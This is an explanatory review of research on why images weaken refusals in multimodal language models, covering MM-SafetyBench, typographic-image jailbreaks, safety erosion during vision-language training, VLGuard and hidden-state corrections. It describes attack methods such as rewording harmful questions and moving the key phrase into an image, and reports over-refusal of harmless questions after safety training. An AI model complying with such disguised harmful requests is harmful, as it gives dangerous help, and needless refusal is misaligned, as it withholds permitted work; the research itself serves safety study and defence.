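# Xin Liu's explanation of why images weaken refusals in multimodal language models

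## What Liu and colleagues claimed, and the experiments behind it

Multimodal language models accept images as well as text and answer in text. Early examples are GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 with image input that OpenAI released in 2023, and LLaVA, an open-source model from the same year. Developers put most language models through safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. During 2023, several research groups found that models refused less reliably when a harmful request came with an image. The remedy depends on the cause, because a developer needs a way to trigger refusals if the model can still refuse but images fail to trigger them, whereas if the model lost some of that ability while learning to handle images, the developer has to restore it through training.

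Xin Liu (刘馨) was among the first to propose an explanation. Liu is a master's student at East China Normal University and a research intern at Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to Liu's own undated web page. Liu's argument appears in two papers. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tests how multimodal models respond to harmful questions with matching images. Yichen Zhu of Midea Group is joint first author with Liu, and the other authors are Jindong Gu, Yunshi Lan, Chao Yang and Yu Qiao. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (2024), by the same team without Gu, surveys the known attacks, defences and test sets.

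### How a multimodal language model is put together

A multimodal language model has three main parts. An image encoder converts a picture into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what the picture contains. A connecting module converts those vectors into a form that a language model can use. The backbone, a text-only language model that usually existed before the other parts were added, combines the converted image with the typed words and writes the answer. *How Many Unicorns Are in This Image?* (Tu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) lists the parts for ten families of open models. The smaller LLaVA, for instance, uses a linear conversion to connect an encoder from OpenAI's CLIP to a backbone called Vicuna, which has about 7 billion of the model's 7.2 billion parameters.

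Safety training happens early in this process and uses text. The backbone's developers train it on large amounts of writing, then teach it to refuse harmful typed requests. Whoever adds vision then connects the encoder to the finished backbone through vision-language training on image-text pairs. These pairs teach the model to describe pictures and answer questions about them, but Tu and colleagues observe that in most cases they neglect safety. This stage adjusts only the connecting module in some models, but in others it also changes the backbone's own weights, which may undo some of the safety training.

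### Three explanations

Liu and colleagues offer three explanations, one in *MM-SafetyBench* and two in the survey, and place the fault in different parts of the model.

In *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu and colleagues hypothesise that a query-relevant image, one that shows or names the subject of the harmful question, activates the connecting module, whose training data usually contained no safety examples. The model then fails to recognise the question as harmful and answers it. When the image is unrelated to the question, on their account, the backbone dominates and the model refuses. The wording of this hypothesis needs some interpretation. LLaVA's connecting module converts every image in the same way, without access to the question, so a relevant image cannot activate it more than an irrelevant one does. Relevance can make a difference only later, when the backbone combines the image with the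 typed words. The hypothesis makes most sense as a claim about that step, because the backbone learned to use the content of images from examples that contained no refusals.

Liu and colleagues also claim in the survey that models with a safety-trained backbone usually reject harmful instructions in typed form but obey the same instructions when the words appear inside an image. Their main evidence is *MM-SafetyBench* itself and SafeBench, a set of 500 typographic images (images that consist of written words) whose creators checked by hand whether models followed the instructions in the images. In another of their examples, researchers added a false line about United States citizenship to a photograph of a Japanese man, and a model that was supposed to protect Japanese citizens' details revealed his. This example fits the claim less well, because the added words misled the model about a fact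 and did not instruct it to do anything.

The survey's other explanation is that vision-language training weakens the backbone's safety training. For this, Liu and colleagues rely on work by others. Tu and colleagues attacked language models and their vision-trained counterparts with text alone, and the attacks succeeded more often on LLaVA than on the backbones it came from. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) joined Llama-2-7b-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a harmless collection of questions and answers about pictures. They tested the model before and after this training on 330 harmful written instructions, and GPT-4 scored each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the top score rose from zero to 18.8%. The harmful content was in the text, so the rise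 does not depend on hiding anything in a picture.

(The survey's own list of three risks from images also includes adversarial perturbations, changes to an image's pixels that people can hardly see. That is a method of attack more than an explanation, and the images in *MM-SafetyBench* involve no such changes, as Liu and colleagues stress in the version they published at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024.)

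The claim about reading and the claim about the backbone describe different faults. If a model refuses typed requests but obeys the same requests in an image, its ability to refuse is intact and the image fails to trigger it. If vision-language training has weakened the backbone, the model should refuse less often even without an image. Giving the same typed questions to the backbone alone and to the multimodal model without an image would help to separate the two. Equal refusal rates would point to a missed trigger, and a lower rate in the multimodal model would point to damage. The hypothesis about the connecting module implies a missed trigger, since it assumes that the backbone would have refused if it had controlled the response. A model can have both faults. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, more than four answers in five still fell short of the top harm score after training,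 which leaves many refusals that an image could bypass.

### The pilot and the benchmark

The hypothesis about the connecting module started from a small pilot on LLaVA-1.5, which Liu and colleagues considered the best open multimodal model of the time. They took 300 harmful questions from three scenarios and paired each with two images, a relevant one from Google Images and a random one from the LLaVA-150K dataset. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing or missing the point. The rate was about 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech with random images, and considerably higher with relevant ones.

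Those low figures are close to the roughly 5% and 4% that the smaller LLaVA-1.5 later produced on the same two subjects without an image. So on these questions, adding a picture did little harm by itself, and the harm seems to have come from the picture's content.

The full benchmark extends the idea to 13 scenarios and 12 models, all from 2023. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the team removed duplicates and any question that GPT-4 itself answered precisely, which left 1,680. GPT-4 then extracted the key phrase from each question, usually the words that make it harmful. The team turned each phrase into three images: a picture from the image generator Stable Diffusion, a typographic image of the phrase in black on white, and a combination with the picture above the words. This gave 5,040 text-image pairs. Finally, the team rewrote each question, replacing the key phrase with a reference to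 the image. A question about a named crime thus becomes one about an unnamed activity, which the model has to identify from the image. GPT-4 judged the answers, after three engineers had compared its verdicts with their own and found them about as good.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the version with 7 billion parameters in its backbone, the attack success rates in percent were as follows.

| Scenario | No image | Generated picture | Typographic image | Both |
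|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5.3 | 22.7 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| Hate speech | 3.8 | 16.6 | 39.9 | 47.9 |
| Malware | 26.3 | 20.5 | 65.9 | 70.5 |
| Economic harm | 3.0 | 4.1 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| Fraud | 9.2 | 20.1 | 72.7 | 66.9 |
| Financial advice | 92.2 | 97.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 |
| Average of all 13 scenarios | 41.0 | 45.4 | 71.5 | 72.1 |

The illegal activity category, for example, has 97 questions. The model answered about 5 of them without an image, 22 with a generated picture, and 77 with the key phrase written out in an image. Adding the picture to the written phrase made little further difference (75 answers).

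The average over all 13 scenarios understates this effect, because in five of them the failure rate was already high without an image. These five cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. Financial advice counts as safe only if the model says that it has no professional qualification and warns of the risks, and on political subjects the model must not express opinions. The two versions of LLaVA-1.5 failed these standards on 79% to 97% of questions before any image was added. Liu and colleagues suspect that Vicuna, the language model it is built on, had too little safety training on such topics. Because these rates had little room to rise, including the five scenarios raises the starting average and makes the average increase smaller.

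The remaining eight scenarios are plainly harmful: illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, economic harm, fraud, pornography and violations of privacy. Their unweighted mean for LLaVA-1.5-7B is about 11% without an image, 16% with generated pictures, 55% with typographic images and 56% with both. These means were calculated from the published table and do not appear in the paper. Written words in an image increase the mean for these scenarios roughly fivefold, but they increase the official average less than twofold.

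### How far the results support the explanation

The fivefold increase may not be due to the image alone, because the question changed too. The model received the harmful question in full when there was no image, but a reworded question without the harmful phrase when there was one. A backbone that had learned to refuse when certain words appear in typed text would refuse less after this rewording, regardless of the image. Wei, Li and colleagues later raised this objection in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026). A cleaner design would have kept the reworded question and supplied the missing phrase elsewhere in the typed text, so that the conditions differed only in whether text or an image conveyed the phrase.

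The pilot is less exposed to this problem, since it appears to have paired the same harmful question with two different images. But it was small, covering one model and three scenarios. Its random images also came from a collection used to train LLaVA, so they differed from the Google images in more than relevance.

The benchmark has one useful control, because it paired generated pictures and typographic images with the same reworded question. The mean over the eight harmful scenarios was 16% for the pictures and 55% for the typographic images, so rewording alone cannot explain the jump. Having the phrase in legible form matters a great deal, but the reason may be simply that a picture often fails to convey which activity the question is about, and a model without that information cannot give a harmful answer.

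This comparison fits poorly with the hypothesis about the connecting module. A generated picture of the key phrase is a query-relevant image and passes through the same module as a typographic one, so it should also weaken refusals, but it barely does. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the pictures lowered the attack success rate in three of the 13 scenarios. In the 13-billion-parameter version, they lowered it in four, including malware, where it fell from 32% to 11%. That version's mean over the eight harmful scenarios barely changed, from 15.6% without an image to 16.1% with a picture. The claim about reading fits these numbers better, because if it is right, written words in particular should weaken refusals.

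The benchmark can't show how much vision-language training damaged the backbone. Its baseline is the multimodal model without an image, so the 11% already includes any such damage, and separating it out would require the corresponding figure for Vicuna alone. (With 44 malware questions, the baseline rate could be 25.0% or 27.3%, but not the 26.3% in the table, which suggests that the runs without images used a different number of questions.) The results for MiniGPT-4, another of the 12 models, are more informative. By the same kind of unweighted mean across the eight harmful scenarios, it answered fewer than 1% of the questions without an image and about 17% with typographic images. Vision-language training can hardly have done much damage to its refusal of typed requests, so general damage does not explain the rise in this model.

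Liu and colleagues also measured only what the models wrote. Their hypothesis is about which part of a model dominates when it receives a relevant image, but different internal processes could produce the same answers. To check the hypothesis, they would have needed to examine the hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the input at each layer, and they did not.

The best evidence that the model could still refuse comes from the defence they tried. They put one sentence in front of each question, asking the model to refuse anything harmful and to explain why. This safety reminder cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 77.3% to 15.7% on a small, 168-question version of the benchmark, and from 72.1% to 17.1% on the full set. In the eight harmful scenarios, the mean rate fell from 56% to about 5%, below the 11% measured with neither image nor reminder.

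Adding a sentence to the input doesn't change the model's weights, so the ability to refuse must have survived in some form, and the model must have been able to connect the contents of the image with harm once something prompted it to check. This suggests that the image failed to trigger refusal, rather than that the model had lost the ability to refuse. It is also evidence against the idea that the model fails to recognise harmful questions. Liu and colleagues argue that the best defence consists in "activating their internal defense mechanisms", which presupposes that those mechanisms exist. However, a strong enough prompt might also compensate for a tendency to refuse that training had weakened but not destroyed. Such a prompt can also make a model refuse harmless questions, which an attack success rate cannot show because it counts only harmful ones.

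A model can also have a low rate because it did not understand the request. Liu and colleagues found models that misread the words in an image, and others that could not follow a two-step question. Given a harmful question and a matching image, MiniGPT-4 described the image. Another model, IDEFICS, asked for more context. Neither model refused or gave harmful help. The benchmark therefore also measures the refusal rate, which counts only responses that open with a refusal. Without it, MiniGPT-4 would look safer than LLaVA with typographic images (17% against 55%), though some of the gap may come from MiniGPT-4 reading the images less well.

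The same problem affects comparisons between backbones. On the small benchmark, the team measured an attack success rate of 77.3% for LLaVA built on Vicuna and 66.7% for a version built on the much smaller Phi-2. They take this as a sign that models that follow instructions better are easier to compromise. If so, the benchmark partly measures competence, and one model could have a higher rate than another even if both were equally likely to refuse a request they understood.

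In the survey, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation was unfinished. They write that the many successful attacks prove multimodal models are vulnerable, but that these attacks lack an in-depth analysis of why they succeed, and that researchers rarely compare their attacks on the same questions. They name a model's architecture, parameters and vision-language training data as influences on safety that still needed study.

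## Does refusal fail to carry over to images, or does vision training wear it away?

In October 2024, two research groups published conflicting analyses. In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that vision-language training preserves the underlying language model's refusals for text but fails to extend them to images. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue that the same training wears refusals away even for text. Liu and colleagues had suggested a version of each explanation but had not tested one against the other. Both groups' figures come from open models of 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters.

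### The case that refusal fails to carry over

Xu and colleagues took 20,531 images from two public datasets of pictures labelled toxic, which show guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, gore and pornography. A version of LLaVA captioned each image to provide a text counterpart with roughly the same content. The team then told three multimodal models to describe the toxic content of either the image or the caption, and also gave the captions to the models' backbones. Another language model judged whether each response was toxic, and the team counted non-toxic responses as refusals. For guns, the refusal rates in percent were as follows.

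| Model | Backbone, caption | Multimodal model, caption | Multimodal model, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 52.5 | 51.9 | 2.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 39.5 | 39.3 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 86.4 | 86.9 | 5.7 |

The results were similar in the other categories, where no multimodal model's refusal rate on captions was more than 3 percentage points below its backbone's, and none refused more than 6% of the images. InstructBLIP provides the clearest evidence, because its developers left the backbone's weights unchanged during vision-language training. That training cannot have worn the refusals away, yet the model refused fewer than 2% of the images in every category.

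A photograph of a knife is a poor test of refusal, though. Describing one helps nobody commit a crime, and most users would want a model to do it. The judge classed more than 99% of LLaVA-1.6's responses to pictures of alcohol as toxic, which suggests a very low threshold for toxicity, and the model may have been wrong to refuse about a third of the alcohol captions. The image task is also more familiar to LLaVA, which is trained on hundreds of thousands of pictures to describe what it sees, whereas describing the toxic content of a caption is an odd request. The gap does show that these models treat the two formats very differently, but it is weaker evidence about requests for harmful help, which Liu's experiments tested.

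Xu and colleagues also looked inside the models for the cause, starting with the layers where refusal of text begins. A language model normally converts only its final hidden state into probabilities for the next word. The team applied the same conversion at every layer, which gives P_j(x), the probability of word x according to layer j, and then calculated how much each word gained from one layer to the next:

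D_j(x) = log [P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x)]

They treated refusal as starting at the first layer where a word such as "sorry" gains more than any other word. They had instructed the models to apologise if the input was toxic, so the method locates refusals that a prompt encouraged. As a check, they blocked the models' attention to the harmful words in the captions, five layers at a time. Refusals fell most when they blocked it at the layers the method had identified.

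Next they averaged each image's hidden states at those layers, did the same for its caption, and measured how closely the two averages point in the same direction. The similarity was well below the score that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, gives the same pairs. Xu and colleagues conclude that the image reaches the refusal layers in a form that those layers do not recognise as harmful. The comparison with CLIP is rough, because similarity scores from different models have no common scale.

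A more direct experiment added the caption's averaged hidden state to the image's hidden states. The models then refused many more images, especially when the team added the caption's state at the refusal layers. The refusal mechanism evidently still works while a model processes an image. But the addition also gives the model the caption's content, which it might well have refused anyway, so the result does not prove that a mismatch between image and text had been blocking the refusal.

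The team's training method, text-guided alignment (TGA), provides stronger evidence. For each training image, TGA uses a generated caption and a related text retrieved from a large collection. At every layer, it trains the model to bring the image's hidden states close to the caption's, and closer to them than the retrieved text's are. The training included no examples of refusing an image. A TGA model built on Mistral-7B refused 30.8% of the gun pictures and 29.4% of the knife pictures, compared with 2.0% and 1.2% for LLaVA-1.6 on the same backbone. Across the seven categories, its refusal rate on images was between 53% and 77% of the backbone's rate on captions, as calculated from the published tables. Its accuracy on general vision tasks was about the same as a comparable LLaVA's.

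Making images resemble text probably could not have brought out refusals unless they had survived in the backbone. However, part of the gain may come from the retrieved texts, because the collection included 5,000 toxic texts and the model can also receive a retrieved text during testing. TGA still beat LLaVA-1.5 without the retrieved texts, but it did better with them. The objection about knives also applies here, since a model that refuses to describe three in ten pictures of knives is not clearly safer.

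### The case that vision training wears refusal away

Lee and colleagues filtered LLaVA's vision-language training data, removing every example that an automatic classifier flagged as unsafe in its text or image, so that harmful data would not explain the outcome. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the rest. The attack success rate on harmful text-only requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, climbing as training went on. It reached 96.2% on tests with images.

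The training did no general damage, since the average score on ordinary language tasks was 51.4% both before and after. The model's refusal rate also fell from 68% to about 20% on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The training therefore seems to have weakened a general readiness to refuse, rather than knowledge of what is harmful.

Lee and colleagues then repeated the training with some of the backbone's layers frozen. Earlier research had identified layers 6 to 14 of this model as important for refusing. Freezing them reduced the attack success rate on text from 58.6% to 41.3%, while freezing the layers below or above them did not help. On images, the rate only fell from 97.3% to 91.5%. Lee and colleagues take this to mean that much of the backbone's safety knowledge concerns text, which is close to what Xu and colleagues argue. (The starting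 figures here differ from the 54.4% and 96.2% reported for the same model elsewhere in the paper, and almost match those for a model built on Vicuna.)

It is unclear whether images contribute to this wear. Qi and colleagues also trained the same backbone on Alpaca and Dolly, two text-only collections of harmless instructions, after removing safety-related examples. The share of answers with the top harm score rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly, not far below the 18.8% with LLaVA's data. Further training without refusals seems to weaken a model's refusals whether or not it involves images. Qi and colleagues also filled the image input with random noise when they tested the vision-trained model, so that test was not quite text-only.

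Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a broader comparison in *SafeBench*, which is unrelated to the set of typographic images with the same name. They tested six groups of multimodal models and their backbone language models on 500 harmful requests, and a jury of five language models judged the answers. Every multimodal model except Yi-VL-6B gave harmful answers more often than its backbone, and four of the backbones gave almost none. However, the multimodal models received a matching image with each request, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of vision training on refusal from the effect of the image.

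The same study shows that the backbone alone does not determine how safe a model is. On the full benchmark of 2,300 requests, Qwen2-VL-7B had an attack success rate of 36.4%, and MiniCPM-V 2.6, which has the same backbone, had 30.5%. The older Qwen-VL-Chat had only 10.4%, although its backbone was less safe than theirs. Ying and colleagues conclude that a good training recipe can make up for weaknesses in the backbone.

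### Why the findings differ

Xu and colleagues found almost no loss of refusals on text, while Lee and colleagues found a large one. The fact that they studied different models can't fully explain this, because the size of the loss varies just as much for a single pair of models. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with its backbone, Vicuna-7B, on text alone, and Lee and colleagues tested the same pair. The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows.

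| Test on text alone | Tested by | Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful instructions (AdvBench) | Zong and colleagues | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| The same with a known attack phrase added | Zong and colleagues | 69.4 | 78.3 |
| Unsafe questions from XSTest | Zong and colleagues | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| SorryBench and WildJailbreak combined | Lee and colleagues | 11.6 | 58.7 |

With the same backbone and training recipe, the increase is 3 percentage points on one test and 47 on another. It is smallest for blatant requests and largest for a collection made up mostly of WildJailbreak, whose requests are disguised to get past safety training. Lee and colleagues report the collection's two parts separately for Llama-2-Chat, where the rate rose from 6.5% to 26.2% on SorryBench and from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak. Vision-language training may therefore leave refusals of blatant requests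 mostly in place and weaken the less secure ones. Xu's captions name guns and knives openly, so tests that use them would miss most of that loss.

Differences in scoring probably contribute too. Zong and colleagues counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success for the attacker, whereas Lee and colleagues used a classifier trained to detect harmful content. The choice of questions and judge can greatly change the measured rate. For Phi-3-Vision, a small model from Microsoft, Ying and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 1.2%, while Lee and colleagues measured 97.7% on images and 85.5% on text. With differences this large, comparing rates between studies makes little sense, and before-and-after comparisons within one study are more reliable.

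Vision training can wear away refusals only if it changes the backbone. Lee and colleagues updated the whole backbone, while InstructBLIP's developers left it unchanged. The training data also matters. Zong and colleagues retrained LLaVA without the 247 training examples that a classifier had flagged as unsafe. On the XSTest questions, this reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate only from 26.5% to 22.5%, still far above the backbone's 9.5%. The 13-billion-parameter version's rate fell from 10.0% to 6.5%, which undid most of the increase over its backbone's 5.5%.

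### Adding the missing safety data

If models answer harmful requests about images because their training lacked refusals, adding refusals should help. Zong and colleagues built a dataset to do this, VLGuard, with 2,000 training images, about half of them harmful. GPT-4 with image input wrote roughly 3,000 instructions and responses for the images. Each harmful image comes with an instruction and an explanation of why the content is harmful. Each safe image comes with a safe instruction and an unsafe one that the model should refuse.

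VLGuard made up only 0.3% of the data when it was mixed into LLaVA-1.5-7B's training, but it cut the attack success rate from 90.4% to zero on FigStep, a test that presents harmful instructions as typographic images. On VLGuard's own test questions, the rate fell from 87.5% to 0.9% for unsafe instructions about safe images, and from 72.6% to 0.9% for harmful images. After training on 500 images, none of them about privacy, the model still refused all the harmful privacy images in the test.

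This success does not decide between the two accounts, because the new refusals could replace ones the model had lost or supply ones it never had. Remedies that work mainly on text or mainly on images are more informative. Zong and colleagues also trained LLaVA on safety examples in text alone. The rate on plain harmful instructions fell from 6.5% to zero, but on FigStep's images it stayed at 87.0%. (Other groups have since had more success on images with text-only training.) Lee and colleagues got nearly the reverse when they mixed VLGuard into the training of their Llama-2-Chat model. Its rate on images fell from 96.2% to 3.1%, while its rate on text fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. A single fault could hardly produce both results, so it seems likely that refusals wear away on text and also fail to carry over to images.

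Zong and colleagues reported large gains on text from VLGuard, which conflicts with Lee's result. On the XSTest questions, for instance, the rate fell from 26.5% to 4.0%. The two studies again used different text tests, as well as different backbones, and the published results don't show which difference mattered.

A second disagreement, about side effects, is easier to explain. When Lee and colleagues applied VLGuard after the vision-language training instead of mixing it in, attack success fell below 1% on both text and images, but the model refused 73.2% of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Zong and colleagues saw the same problem when they used VLGuard by itself, with the share of such questions that LLaVA answered falling from 91.2% to 41.6%. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data raised this to 80.8%. Lee and colleagues limited the side effects in another way,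 by averaging the over-cautious model's weights with those of a more capable but less safe one. The merged model kept attack success below 1% and lost only a little accuracy on vision tasks.

*Safety Mirage* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on what VLGuard teaches. It found that after LLaVA-1.5-7B was trained with VLGuard mixed in, its refusals depended partly on superficial features of a question's wording, because those features happened to be common in the harmful training questions and rare in the harmless ones, or vice versa. A small wording change that preserved the meaning raised the attack success rate on VLGuard's harmful questions from near zero to 29%. Paraphrases without the relevant feature had little effect. The opposite change in wording made the model refuse harmless questions.

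This makes it harder to infer why images weaken refusals from which remedy works. Some of the model's near-perfect scores came from a shortcut in the text, so they overstate how well it had learned to recognise harm in images. The shortcut might also explain part of the success on privacy images, if those questions were worded like the rest of VLGuard, though neither team tested this. Chen and colleagues instead propose machine unlearning, which removes harmful knowledge from the model without teaching it to pair questions with refusals. In their experiments, it reduced both successful attacks and needless refusals.

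Researchers no longer rely only on imitating model refusals. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, survey newer methods that train on pairs of better and worse answers or change the model's hidden states as it runs. Lee and colleagues had already trained a model built on Tulu-2 with SPA-VL, a dataset of such answer pairs. The attack success rate fell from 95.4% to 14.0% on images and from 64.7% to 19.5% on text, but refusals of harmless questions rose from 14.4% to 42.0%. Chen and colleagues found that question wordings are unevenly distributed in SPA-VL too, so changing the training method does not by itself remove the problem.

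## What an image changes inside the model

When a model refuses a typed request but answers it with a picture attached, the picture must have changed something inside the model before the first word of the answer. Researchers have looked for that change in the hidden states and disagree about what it is. One group holds that an image makes the model represent a harmful request as harmless, while another holds that the model still represents the request as harmful but no longer refuses it. Most of the evidence comes from LLaVA-1.5-7B.

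### Images move the hidden states

Both accounts build on a finding by Qin Liu, Shang and colleagues in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (2024). (Qin Liu is not part of Xin Liu's team.) They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 openly harmful questions paired with harmless, irrelevant pictures. They kept each question the same and changed what came with it. Another language model judged the answers, and some of the percentages it judged unsafe are given below.

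| Model | Original picture | Blank image | Caption instead of picture | Question alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5 | 56.9 | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8 | 38.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1 | 52.4 | 5.3 | 4.1 |

These models refused nearly all the questions in text form, so a loss of refusals on text can't explain the result. Describing the picture in words reduced refusals only slightly.

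Qin Liu and colleagues then compared the hidden states at the last position of the input, just before the model starts its answer. Inputs with an image, even a blank one, formed one cluster, and text-only inputs formed another. They argue that an image pushes the hidden states out of the range in which the backbone learned to refuse, because developers train the image encoder and the backbone separately. The clusters alone are weak evidence for this, since an image adds hundreds of vectors to the input and should shift the hidden states anyway.

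The team got better evidence by intervening on the model's hidden states. For each question, they measured how a blank image changed the hidden states at every layer, then subtracted that change while the model processed the real picture. LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate fell from 61.5% to 3.2%. Something in that change therefore suppresses refusals, but because the method subtracts all of it, the result can't show which part is responsible.

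### The case that the model misjudges the harm

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, tried to isolate the part of an image's effect that concerns safety. They trained simple classifiers to tell safe requests from unsafe ones using only the hidden states at one layer. In the unsafe requests, the picture supplied the harmful content. For example, a question about making "this product" came with a picture of a bomb. For the text-only versions, they replaced each picture with a caption.

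The classifiers were about 90% accurate on text in the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, but only about 60% accurate on the versions with pictures. There they labelled about 95% of the safe requests "safe", but also about 70% of the unsafe ones. Classifiers trained on the picture versions also reached only about 65%. An unfamiliar format could explain the first classifiers' drop but not this result, which suggests that the hidden states for the picture versions contained little usable information about harm.

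The team also defined a safety direction, which runs from the average hidden state for unsafe text to the average for safe text. They used cosine similarity to compare this direction with the change in hidden state between the caption version of a request and the picture version. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are unrelated. It was above 0.7 for the requests that the models answered and below 0.2 for those they refused. Zou and colleagues conclude that images shift a request's hidden state in the safe direction, and that the model then answers because it classifies the request as harmless.

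Their remedy, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the image's effect that lies along the safety direction. On MM-SafetyBench's images that combine a picture with text, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's average attack success rate from 70.5% to 43.6%. The advice and political categories again keep the average high. For illegal activity alone, the rate fell from 78.3% to 7.2%.

The same measurements suggest why a safety reminder works and why it can backfire. Zou and colleagues found that such a reminder moved the hidden states towards the "unsafe" side for both harmful and harmless requests, which would make a model refuse more of both.

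However, the low classifier accuracy could reflect poor reading of pictures more than a distorted sense of harm, which would be a simpler explanation. The model that wrote the captions was given the request, so a caption may name the harm more plainly than the picture shows it. A text classifier may only have had to detect a word like "bomb". The picture may not convey the activity at all, especially for subjects such as fraud and privacy.

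### The case that the model recognises the harm but does not refuse

Wei and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by keeping the full harmful request in the text and adding an image. The request is then clear without the image, and its wording stays the same when the image is added. They studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B and InternVL-Chat-19B.

Wei and colleagues sorted requests into three groups: harmless ones, harmful ones that the model refused, and harmful ones that it answered. In a two-dimensional plot of LLaVA's hidden states, one axis separated harmful from harmless requests and the other separated refused from answered ones. If images made harmful requests look harmless, the harmful requests that the model answered would have been grouped with the harmless ones. Classifiers also told the three groups apart almost perfectly in the middle and later layers. Many of the harmful answers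 contained safety warnings, for example ending a set of instructions with a reminder that the activity is illegal. Wei and colleagues conclude that the model detects the harm but still fails to refuse.

Both observations are weaker than they look. The harmless requests came from LLaVA's training data and the harmful ones from two safety tests, so differences in style or subject could help a classifier separate them. The team detected warnings by searching for keywords, including ordinary phrases such as "it is essential to". In the paper's example, that phrase introduces advice on avoiding detection, although the same answer ends with a genuine warning. A warning at the end of an answer may also be a response to what the model has just written, in which case it is weak evidence of what the model had detected before it started answering.

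The paper's main contribution is a measure of how far an image moves a request from refusal towards an answer. At each layer, the team averaged the hidden states of refused requests and those of answered requests, both with images. The direction d points from the first average to the second, scaled to length 1:

d = (average answered − average refused) / length of (average answered − average refused)

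For any request, let h_text be the hidden state without the image and h_image the hidden state with it. The shift s is the part of the image's effect that lies along d:

s = (h_image − h_text) · d

The correction, called JRS-Rem, subtracts that part and leaves the rest:

h_corrected = h_image − s d

Suppose a hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands. The text alone gives (2, 1), the text with an image gives (3, 3), and d is (0, 1). The image changes the state by (1, 2), so s = 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. Subtracting s × d, which is (0, 2), from (3, 3) gives (3, 1). This returns the second number to its text-only value, while the first keeps the change made by the image, which might represent what the picture shows. The method applies this correction only if the ratio of s to the length of the whole change is more than 0.2. Here the ratio is about 0.9. In the real models, it was typically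 above 0.3 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.1 for harmless ones.

Wei and colleagues estimated d from 50 answered and 50 refused requests in HADES, another set of harmful requests with images, and kept those requests out of the tests. They compared their correction with the two earlier ones on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using images that combined a picture with text. The attack success rates, in percent, were as follows.

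| Test | No correction | Qin Liu and colleagues | Zou and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, harm in the text | 81.4 | 48.7 | 45.7 | 11.7 |
| HADES, harm in the text | 84.9 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 12.4 |
| MM-SafetyBench, harm in the image | 67.2 | 30.1 | 38.3 | 19.1 |
| HADES, harm in the image | 67.0 | 52.6 | 60.4 | 35.3 |

The correction left LLaVA's score on MME, a test of general vision ability, unchanged at 1,755. Subtracting the whole effect of a blank image, as Qin Liu's method does, cut it to 680, which supports the idea that only part of the shift concerns refusal. (Qin Liu's team had reported much smaller losses on other tests. On ScienceQA, which both teams used, they measured a drop of about 2 points, against 19 in Wei's experiments.)

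To test whether d affects refusal rather than merely accompanying it, the team changed the hidden states without changing the request or the image. The more of the shift they removed, the fewer harmful requests the model answered. Removing an equal amount in a random direction made almost no difference. When they moved the hidden states of refused requests along d, the model answered most of those requests, while random changes of the same size had hardly any effect. Directions estimated from other datasets, or from a single category of harm, worked about as well.

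### Relevant images and blank ones

These measurements allow a better test of Xin Liu's hypothesis that relevant images weaken refusals, while with irrelevant ones the backbone still determines the response. HADES contains five generated pictures for every harmful request. Wei and colleagues used CLIP to rank the five by how closely they matched the text, so the same requests appeared at every rank. Closer matches were associated with a larger shift and more harmful answers. Covering the pictures with noise reduced both, and the shift and the attack success rate rose again as more of the picture became visible.

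Ying and colleagues found a similar result with a different method. They paired 500 harmful requests with six types of image: solid black, solid white, random noise, an unrelated picture, a picture generated from the request's keywords, and one that they had revised until it closely matched the request. The closely matched pictures drew the most unsafe answers. The four irrelevant types had no consistent ranking across models. Black images, for instance, were the most harmful of the four for CogVLM and the least harmful for LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B.

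So relevance does matter, as Xin Liu and colleagues thought, but the other half of their hypothesis has less support. Wei and colleagues report that a blank image, which is about as irrelevant as an image can be, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate on HADES by 28 percentage points. In Qin Liu's experiment, a blank image did nearly as much damage as the original picture in two models and more in the third. Ying and colleagues' comparison of image types can't settle the matter because it had no condition without an image.

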